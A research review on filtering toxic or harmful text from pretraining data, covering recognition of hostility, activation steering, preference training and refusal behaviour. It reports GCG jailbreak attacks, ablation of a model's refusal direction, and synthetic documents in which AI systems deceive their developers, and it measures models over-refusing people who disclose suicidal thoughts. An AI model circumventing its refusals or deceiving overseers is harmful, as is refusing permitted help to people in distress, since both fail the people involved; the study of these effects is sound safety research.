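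Stricter filters also leave less text of every kind, which could explain the trend instead of the missing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues didn't run the obvious control of deleting the same amount of text at random. They suggest that the question-answering losses, in particular, may come from having less training data.

Some of their other results count against that explanation for recognition. Removing code and mathematics took away 19% of the Pile and did no harm, and the strict quality filter discarded more than half of C4 and improved recognition. The amount of training also stayed about the same, because filtering reduced the variety of text but not the number of training steps. The published settings are 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long, or about 185 billion tokens per model. Even so, code and poorly written pages are not a random sample, so these comparisons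 can't replace the missing control.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran such a control on a very small scale, training models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. Deleting all the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, slightly lowered scores for grammar and world knowledge. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered them equally, although it reduced the models' social bias less. This supports the idea that general losses come from removing text, rather than from removing toxicity in particular. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true of recognising hostility.

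The recognition tests also came after fine-tuning, in which each model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 labelled examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. A model pretrained on little abusive text was therefore trained on a great deal of it before being tested. Fine-tuning may have repaired most of the damage, in which case a developer building a moderation tool can repair it too. But the loss before fine-tuning could have been much larger, and a general assistant may never get this specialised training. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings also apply to models that work from prompts alone, but say they can't establish how well.

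*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this expectation. As the researchers added toxic forum posts to a fixed amount of clean training text, 1-billion-parameter models got steadily better at detecting toxicity on ToxiGen, without being fine-tuned for the task.

### An earlier experiment with a word list

Two years before the Longpre study, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, compared a word list with a subtler filter. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that express views they wanted to remove, such as a statement that one race is inferior to another. A language model then estimated how likely each phrase *t* was to follow the opening of each document *d*. The filter deleted a document if

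max over *t* of log p(*t* | *d*) > −4.0

If a racist sentence would be an unsurprising continuation of a page, the page probably expresses similar views. Testing for this can catch hateful writing that contains no slurs, which a word list can't.

The filter also flags a lot of harmless writing. Eleven of the company's staff read samples and judged that 83% of the documents proposed for deletion were harmless, 9.4% were harmful, and 5.9% discussed or opposed hateful views. Among the documents the filter would keep, they judged 0.7% harmful.

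Ngo and colleagues then trained models of 355 million parameters and tested them on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage using its wider context. They also measured how toxic the models' worst outputs were.

| Training text | LAMBADA accuracy | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 0.93 |
| Word list | 62.19% | 0.88 |
| Word list, then likelihood filter | 67.54% | 0.78 |

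The word list appears to have lowered accuracy by nearly six points, and the likelihood filter by almost nothing. The second result is odd because Ngo and colleagues applied the likelihood filter after the word list, so the model in the last row was also trained without the pages the list had removed. Its accuracy was still almost as high as the unfiltered model's. They suggest that the likelihood filter left a better corpus overall. Another possible explanation is that the model trained with the word list alone turned out unusually badly.

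A smaller comparison suggests that filtering with the word list did weaken the model somewhat. With 128-million-parameter models, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 48.97% when trained on unfiltered text to 46.15% when trained on text filtered with the word list. The gap barely changed when Ngo and colleagues dropped test passages containing listed words, so the filtered model wasn't failing just because it had never learned those words. Deleting whole pages may have removed ordinary writing that would have helped it follow a passage. But LAMBADA tests prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether either filter affected the recognition of hostility.

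### Why Meta left Llama 2's data unfiltered

Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data for Llama 2, one of the most widely used open models of its time. The model's technical report (*Llama 2*, 2023) gives three reasons. Keeping the text would make the model useful for more tasks, including hate speech classification, avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data, and reduce the number of examples the model needed to learn safe behaviour in later training.

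The report cites earlier research for the last of these reasons. It adds that Meta's own less filtered models needed fewer examples, but gives no figures for this and doesn't compare Llama 2 with a filtered version of the same model. The decision is therefore evidence of what a large developer believed, but doesn't show how much filtering would have weakened the model's recognition of hostility.

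Meta may also have had little to remove. It found that about 0.2% of the English documents it checked scored 0.5 or more on a classifier based on HateBERT. In the Longpre study, filtering at the same threshold with the Perspective API removed 24% of C4. The corpora and classifiers were different, and Meta averaged the scores of all the lines in a document, which would hide one abusive paragraph in a long page. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a toxicity score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

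Leaving the toxic text in may have made Llama 2 more likely to produce it. Given prompts from ToxiGen, the pretrained Llama 2 models produced toxic text 21% to 26% of the time, depending on their size, compared with 14.5% for the smaller version of Falcon, a rival open model. Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than other models on this test, and warned developers to add safety training before using the model.

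Developers still differ on this. Reflection filtered the pretraining text for its 2026 model Beam. It also trained a second copy of the model specifically for safety, then used that copy as one of two teachers for the final version.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Longpre comparison on a larger model. Later work cites the result more often than it tests it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's review of filters both rely on it for the claim that filtering makes models worse at identifying toxicity. Newer experiments on cleaned data often don't measure that ability. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), for example, rewrites toxic passages instead of deleting them and reports a negligible effect on downstream performance, but a model could keep its general performance and still get worse at recognising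 abuse.

One recent result shows that a larger model can recognise hostility after training on filtered text. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on Dolma, a corpus that had been filtered for toxic content (*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, 2025). *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) tested the model on the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen, after removing texts that appear word for word in Dolma, and it scored 0.870. A LLaMA-3 model scored 0.915, while small classifiers trained on three other hate-speech datasets scored between 0.559 and 0.739.

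The gap between OLMo-7B and LLaMA-3 can't be attributed to filtering, because the models differ in many other ways and LLaMA-3's training data is not public. OLMo-7B's good score doesn't rule out a loss from filtering either. ToxiGen changed less than any other test in the Longpre study, and OLMo-7B probably resembles the mildly filtered models more than the most strictly filtered ones, because Dolma's toxicity classifier removed less than 1% of mentions when Stranisci and Hardmeier tried it.

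The effect may be smaller in today's models because they are trained on far more text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as each Longpre model. If a filter misses the same proportion of abusive text, about 80 times as much of it remains in the larger corpus, along with many more news reports, court records and novels that describe abuse.

But the effects of pretraining data don't always shrink as models grow. Longpre and colleagues also tested models on material from different years than their pretraining text. After fine-tuning, each year of mismatch lowered the scores of their 1.5-billion-parameter models by 0.41 points on average, compared with 0.08 for models of 20 million parameters. Larger models may have learned more detail from their pretraining text, so that a mismatch lowered their scores more.

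To settle the matter, researchers would need to pretrain models of several sizes on three versions of the same corpus: one intact, one filtered for toxicity and one with the same amount of text deleted at random. They would also need to repeat each run and test how well the models recognise hostility when prompted and after fine-tuning.

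## Steering a model away from toxicity it has read

Filtering makes a base model's writing less toxic, but few people use a base model directly. Developers first prompt it, steer it or train it further, and care how it behaves afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that a model may be easier to control at this stage if it has read some abuse. They pretrained small models with varying amounts of toxic forum text, then tried several ways of making them less toxic. With every method, a model that had read a moderate amount of abuse ended up less toxic than one that had read almost none.

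Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, builds on evidence that post-training leaves a model able to write abuse and tends only to bypass the mechanism responsible. Further training can bring the behaviour back, sometimes by accident. Li and colleagues reason that if developers can't remove the ability, they may do better to give the model a clear internal representation of toxicity and then suppress it.

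### How activation steering works

For every token in a text, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the "linear representation hypothesis", which holds that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in this space.

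To find a direction for toxicity, researchers run toxic and harmless texts through the model and record the activations. They can then subtract the average for the harmless texts from the average for the toxic ones. Alternatively, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether a text is toxic, and take the direction that the probe relies on. Activation steering adds this direction to the activations while the model writes:

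h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from toxicity. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer can change the strength or switch the steering off at any time.

Steering a model away from toxicity also changes other traits whose directions overlap with the toxicity direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. If the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from informality, and the model may sound stiff as well as polite. With a cosine of 0.1, the same steering moves them 1 unit away from informality.

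### Entanglement and its lower limit

Li and colleagues measure this overlap as *entanglement*. For concept i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, it is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A concept's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and the direction of any other concept. The definition uses the absolute value because steering against one concept also disturbs a concept that points in exactly the opposite direction.

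Some entanglement is unavoidable when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For N concepts in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound limits how low the highest entanglement can go:

max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Three concepts in a plane give √(1/4) = 0.5, which corresponds to lines 60° apart. Twelve concepts in four dimensions give √(8/44), or about 0.43.

The limit is much lower in a real language model. Li and colleagues' main models have 1,024 dimensions, and even with 100,000 concepts the formula gives a limit of only about 0.03. Nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents, but there seems to be room to keep most directions nearly at right angles. Serious entanglement would therefore have to come from an uneven arrangement, in which some concepts are crowded together while others are well separated.

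### Why a rare concept might overlap with others

To test whether rare concepts get crowded, Li and colleagues trained tiny models on sequences generated by three cyclic Markov chains, which are sets of rules for stepping from one symbol to the next until the sequence returns to its start. The chains used the same four symbols but had different rules. Each chain could produce four sequences, and each of the 12 sequences counted as a concept. The models had only four dimensions, so the directions representing the 12 concepts had to overlap.

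Two of the chains were always common in the training data. Li and colleagues varied the third chain's share and trained ten models on each mixture. Sequences from the two common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum of 0.43. Sequences from the third chain were more entangled when they were rare, but their entanglement dropped sharply as their share of the data grew, approaching that of the common sequences.

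A plausible explanation is that training reduces average prediction error over the whole corpus. Giving a rare concept its own direction would barely lower that average, while using the same space for something common could improve predictions about it. Merullo and colleagues had already studied a related link between how often facts appear in pretraining and whether a model represents them linearly.

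A filtered corpus contains little toxic text, so the model's internal direction for toxicity might overlap with its directions for common, harmless concepts. Steering hard against toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on language models.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

The researchers used the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text, taken from C4, fixed and added posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The proportion of 4chan posts rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

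General ability hardly changed with the share of 4chan text in the training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score about 25%, though, so these models had little knowledge to lose. Their average on eight other benchmarks was 0.51 or 0.52.

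To look for toxicity inside the models, Li and colleagues then trained a separate probe on each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, using 8,960 labelled texts from ToxiGen. On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, which matters because Li and colleagues steer only the few heads that best distinguish toxic text.

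### What steering achieved

Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They gave each model 3,000 text openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts, and had the Perspective API score the continuations from 0 to 100.

They also measured how much each method harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, using the cross-entropy loss on a set of web pages. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p, and the reported figure is the average over many tokens. Raising e to the power of this average gives the perplexity, so a loss of 2.60 means a perplexity of about 13.5, and a loss of 2.88 means about 17.8. A model with a higher loss predicts ordinary text less well, and its own writing is usually less fluent.

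The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan text.

| Method | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
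| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic on both tests, but steering reversed the order. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 16.25, with a loss of 2.65, while medium steering lowered the clean model's score only to 28.31, with a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model was therefore both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text.

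The written instruction gives a simpler comparison because it left the 4chan model's loss unchanged. It lowered that model's toxicity score by more than 20 points on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model's score fell by 9 points on ToxiGen and barely changed on RealToxicityPrompts.

Comparing the steered models at equal loss is fairer than comparing them row by row, because the same nominal strength disturbed the 4chan model more. Strong steering severely damaged that model, raising its loss to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25. Linear interpolation between the clean model's results gives an estimate of how toxic the clean model would have been at the 4chan model's loss.

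| Loss | ToxiGen: clean (estimated) | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean (estimated) | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.25 | 23.8 | 20.09 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.19 | 14.7 | 14.28 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model keeps a large advantage at both loss levels. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage is about four points at the lower loss and almost disappears at the higher one. The probes were trained on ToxiGen to detect toxicity, which may be why steering helped so much more on that dataset.

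Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity increased again but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues conclude that 10% works best for models of this size and advise other developers to find their own figure by experiment.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and attacks

Li and colleagues also tested two common post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers.

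| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model with 10% 4chan text scored less than two points below the clean model on ToxiGen. After DPO, it scored more than 11 points below on ToxiGen and almost 17 below on RealToxicityPrompts, with nearly the same loss. DPO may widen the gap because it learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, which could be easier for a model that already separates them internally. Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation. A developer who used only supervised fine-tuning would gain very little from the toxic text.

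They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so some attacks on it may have failed because it could no longer write a useful answer.

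### Would filtering make a model harder to steer?

Li and colleagues added toxic text to a clean corpus and never filtered a natural one, so they overstate their result when they call it "a definitive answer" to whether toxic data should be filtered. In Mendu and colleagues' web corpora, only a few per cent of pages were toxic, so the nearest comparison in the experiment is between 5% 4chan text and none. At 5%, the gain on ToxiGen was about five points with DPO and under one with supervised fine-tuning. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was almost ten with DPO and just under two with fine-tuning. A moderate filter leaves some toxic text behind, so the loss from using one might be smaller than these gains.

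All the added text came from 4chan, whose posts differ from ordinary web pages in slang, length and subject as well as in hostility. The toxicity direction in the 4chan model may therefore partly encode the forum's style, and steering against that direction may lower the toxicity score partly by making the text less like a forum post.

The probes separated ToxiGen's toxic texts from its harmless ones better in the 4chan model, even though those texts didn't come from 4chan, so the model had learned something that applied beyond the forum. But when Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, they counted only about 11 toxic ones for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean one. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "Jew" and "Jews", while the clean model's includes "Gay". Both directions seem to mix hostility with the names of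 groups that are often its targets. Adding the same amount of harmless forum conversation to C4 would have made a useful control.

The language-model experiment didn't measure entanglement. Li and colleagues could calculate it in the tiny models because they had created every concept. In the larger models they measured how well a probe separates toxic from harmless text, and a direction can separate them well and still overlap with many other concepts. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have done less collateral damage there, but at the same nominal strength it did more. This comparison isn't decisive, because the same setting may move the two models' activations by different distances. The steering results could hold even if reduced entanglement doesn't explain them.

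Finally, the models were small and trained on little text. With a much larger corpus, the toxic text that slips through a filter might be enough to give the model a clear direction for toxicity, as it might be enough for recognition.

### Similar results with other harmful text

No direct replication of the 4chan experiment seems to exist, but two studies from 2026 report a similar pattern with other material. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on general web text, varying only the material about AI systems. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, for example by deceiving their developers. The researchers then posed scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the bad one. In the tests after post-training, they also told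 the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices: base model | Bad choices: after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Bad-behaviour documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad-behaviour documents only in mid-training | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad-behaviour documents only in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 42.6% |

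The model that read about bad behaviour throughout pretraining behaved worse than the unfiltered and filtered models before post-training, but better than both afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make the behaviour easier to target in post-training, which is the same explanation Li and colleagues give for toxicity.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Documents of the same kind made the final model worse when they appeared only late in training, although those models also read far fewer of them, so timing isn't the only difference. The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one both before and after post-training. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, and they couldn't explain why the model trained on bad-behaviour documents throughout improved sharply early in mid-training. Their result supports the idea that a worse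 base model can become a better assistant, but it doesn't support a general rule against filtering.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text judged safe. The others were also trained on harmful material that the researchers had rewritten to explain the danger, turned into refusals or, in some versions, marked with a warning label. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often. Probes also separated safe from unsafe text best when the extra material was present from the start of pretraining, especially with the labels, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding on probes. But the benefit may have come from the added explanations, refusals and labels, so raw abuse might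 not have the same effect.

### The last text a model reads before post-training

Pretraining can also affect how a model responds to later training in ways that don't show beforehand. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then received identical supervised fine-tuning, after which they performed about equally well on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general tests.

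The copies diverged when the researchers trained them further with DPO on general helpfulness preferences, which tends to erode refusals. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy last trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy last trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced the same pattern, with drops of 16.9 and 6.1 points. The effect also appeared in Pythia, another model family, though those copies started with different refusal rates.

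The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first. Explicit refusal phrases don't seem to explain the protection, because a collection of writing about norms and AI behaviour contained more of them and gave no consistent benefit.

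This supports Li and colleagues' broader claim that developers should judge pretraining data by what happens after post-training. But while toxic text made an unwanted behaviour easier to remove, safety text made a wanted behaviour harder to lose, which might be a nuisance to a developer who later wanted the model to refuse less. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general tests.

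The benefit depended on how large the final portion of safety text was relative to all earlier training. In a comparison where some test prompts overlapped with the safety text, the benefit was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of earlier training. It fell to 3.0 points at about 0.1%, with wide variation between runs, and to 0.5 points for a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. That model would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1%.

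### Choosing the text that defines the direction

Steering depends on the examples used to find a direction as well as on the pretraining text. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) asked whether examples from a model's own fine-tuning data work best. They built refusal directions from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers each time. Three of the datasets came from the fine-tuning data of Tülu-3-8B, an open assistant model. They then tried a range of steering strengths and measured the share of test prompts on which steering could switch the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse, and averaged the two results.

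The best dataset for steering Tülu came from its own training data and scored 0.990. Bodin and colleagues conclude that a model's own training data can improve steering, but their results support this only weakly. An outside dataset came second, at 0.977, and examples from the CoCoNot dataset scored 0.924 if Tülu had trained on them and 0.928 if it hadn't.

A comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven datasets, also suggests that familiarity with the examples doesn't matter. If it did, Tülu's lead over Llama should be larger on the datasets Tülu trained on, but it averages 0.045 on those and 0.070 on the others. Some datasets seem to define refusal more clearly than others. Researchers who compare the steerability of filtered and unfiltered models therefore need to try more than one set of examples, or they may mistake a poor steering direction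 for a concept the model lacks.

The steering method matters as well. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steering to produce examples of bad behaviour for training safety detectors. The researchers steered every layer of OLMo-7B, and none of their four methods produced toxic examples as useful as those from ordinary prompting. For three other concepts, the best steering did better than prompting. OLMo-7B's pretraining corpus had been filtered for toxicity, so Li and colleagues would predict the failure on toxicity. But the study had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison, and steering every layer is less targeted than steering 30 selected heads.

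A model may be able to express an emotion before developers can steer it towards that emotion. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested copies of the model CrystalCoder saved at successive points in its training. They found directions for six emotions in each copy, added them to the activations and had ChatGPT rate the emotional intensity of the output. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training and then became much stronger, although earlier copies could already express anger when prompted. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that simple steering fails when a model represents a concept in a form that no single direction captures.

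Fear and anger became steerable fairly early in CrystalCoder's training. Sadness, disgust and surprise became steerable later, and steering still had weaker effects on them at the end of training. She et al. didn't vary the training text, so they can't say whether more sad writing would have made sadness easier to steer.

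## Discussing and responding to what the model has hardly read

A chatbot that receives a message about suicide can decline to discuss it, explain the subject, or help the person who wrote. These responses require different knowledge, so filtering the pretraining text might damage one and leave another intact. A model only has to recognize the topic to decline, but it also needs facts to explain it. To help, it needs facts, a grasp of the writer's situation, and some knowledge of how people in that situation react to what others tell them.

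Filtering experiments have tested how models refuse and explain, but on subjects other than distress. The most detailed, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed medical text from a pretraining corpus and tested both.

### Taking medicine out of a corpus

Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether filtering can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Small models have too little of that knowledge to measure, so the researchers filtered out medicine instead and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, either unfiltered or filtered in one of three ways, and compared the results.

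Document filtering deleted every page that a classifier judged to be medical. Loss masking kept the whole page, so the model read the medical tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. Token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read the original token.

Filtering by token makes sense because medical text is scattered across documents. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still misses remarks about illness in other documents. To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features people can interpret. They marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features,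 then trained a classifier that needs little compute on those labels.

Among the largest models, removing tokens impaired the prediction of medical papers far more than removing whole documents did. An unfiltered model could match the token-removal model on this task with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Their scores on subjects outside medicine and biology stayed about the same, while token removal lowered biology scores slightly.

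Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat and asked them health questions that people often search for. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged the answers. The token-filtered model's answers were about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. (A caption in the same paper gives these figures as three times and up to twenty times.) Document filtering did less damage. All the models followed general instructions about equally well, although this comparison used only one training run of each.

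The wrong answers were often fluent. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the loss-masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the token-removal model wrote about therapy and the need for empathy. Both answers are closer to psychology than medicine, perhaps because the corpus still contained plenty of psychology. Rathi and Radford excluded psychiatry, mental illness and psychology from their definition of medical text, so their experiment doesn't show what a model would lose if those subjects were missing.

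It does show that a model can lose knowledge of a subject without losing its general ability to follow instructions. How far this applies to distress depends on what the filter deletes. A filter that removed only first-person accounts of despair would leave textbooks and public health pages, so the model could probably still explain to a student why a panic attack feels like a heart attack, but it would be less able to describe what having one is like.

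### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

Developers may still want to control how a model behaves on a subject they have filtered out, for example by having it decline politely. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models a little further. The models learned to refuse health questions in one sentence and to answer general instructions normally. The researchers then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

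The model trained with token removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. It did somewhat better when the models learned to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, but the token-removal model still did best.

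This seems to contradict the research on toxicity, in which models trained on less abuse were worse at recognising it and, in Li and colleagues' experiments, harder to steer away from it. Differences in method explain part of the conflict. Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents. Doing the same in the medical experiment made the model harder to control, and only removing tokens made refusals easier to teach.

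The tasks also differed, since neither Longpre's team nor Li's trained a model to refuse a whole subject. Rathi and Radford argue that refusing a whole subject is much easier than recognising toxicity, because the model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Toxic text is mostly made up of words the model has also read in harmless contexts, so unfamiliarity is a less reliable sign of toxicity.

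Two of their results fit this explanation. The loss-masked model had read the medical tokens as context, so they were more familiar to it, and it gained no advantage in refusing. Rathi and Radford also trained probes on the activations of 61-million-parameter models. The probes could separate neurology or infectious disease from non-medical text about equally well whether or not the model's corpus had been filtered. But with token filtering, they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The activations of these filtered models still showed that a text was medical but carried much less information about which branch of medicine it came from.

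Identifying only the subject of a message would be a serious weakness in a model that deals with distress. A novelist's question, a widow's account of her husband's death and a message from someone in danger can all be about suicide. Such a model could refuse all three or answer all three, but it couldn't treat them differently. It may not even be able to identify the subject by its unfamiliarity, since people express despair in ordinary words such as "tired", "sorry" and "home".

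*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes knowledge refusals, where the model lacks an answer, from safety refusals, where an answer would be unsafe. Teaching models safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second substantially reduced their general ability and the correctness of their answers, while the opposite order preserved both. The refusal trained in the medical experiment looks like a safety refusal, but if Rathi and Radford are right, the filtered model learned it by detecting gaps in its knowledge.

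### Filters for narrow, dangerous knowledge

Other experiments support the finding that developers can remove a narrow subject without much general damage. The Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

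In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and they observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. A model trained on little text about grief might likewise be able to use a good guide to grief included in its prompt.

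Researchers disagree on how easily later training can restore what a filter removes. *DETER* (2026) tested medical filtering in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, and a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted attempts to restore their knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The two studies measured different things, and a model may learn to imitate a field's prose long before it can answer questions about the field. A developer who tried to make up for a distress filter in post-training could likewise get a model that sounds caring but gives poor advice.

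None of the benchmarks in these studies included a conversation with a distressed person, so a model trained on filtered text could have the same average score and still be worse at helping someone in distress.

### When refusing is the failure

A model should refuse a request for self-harm instructions but reply to someone who discloses that they want to die. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models confuse the two. Eight models were given about 3,200 social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and another model judged whether each reply engaged with the writer. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B failed with 10% to 19%, and most of the other models almost never failed.

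The judge also checked the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the writer had disclosed, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% depending on the model, so many models that rarely refused still replied badly.

Goel and colleagues then gave the models labels for themes such as loneliness and self-hate along with the Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Suppressing refusal inside the model had a similar effect. Using no examples about suicide, the team found a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and removed it. On a set of Reddit posts that included all those Llama had refused, refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, while faulty replies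 rose from 48.2% to 71.9%.

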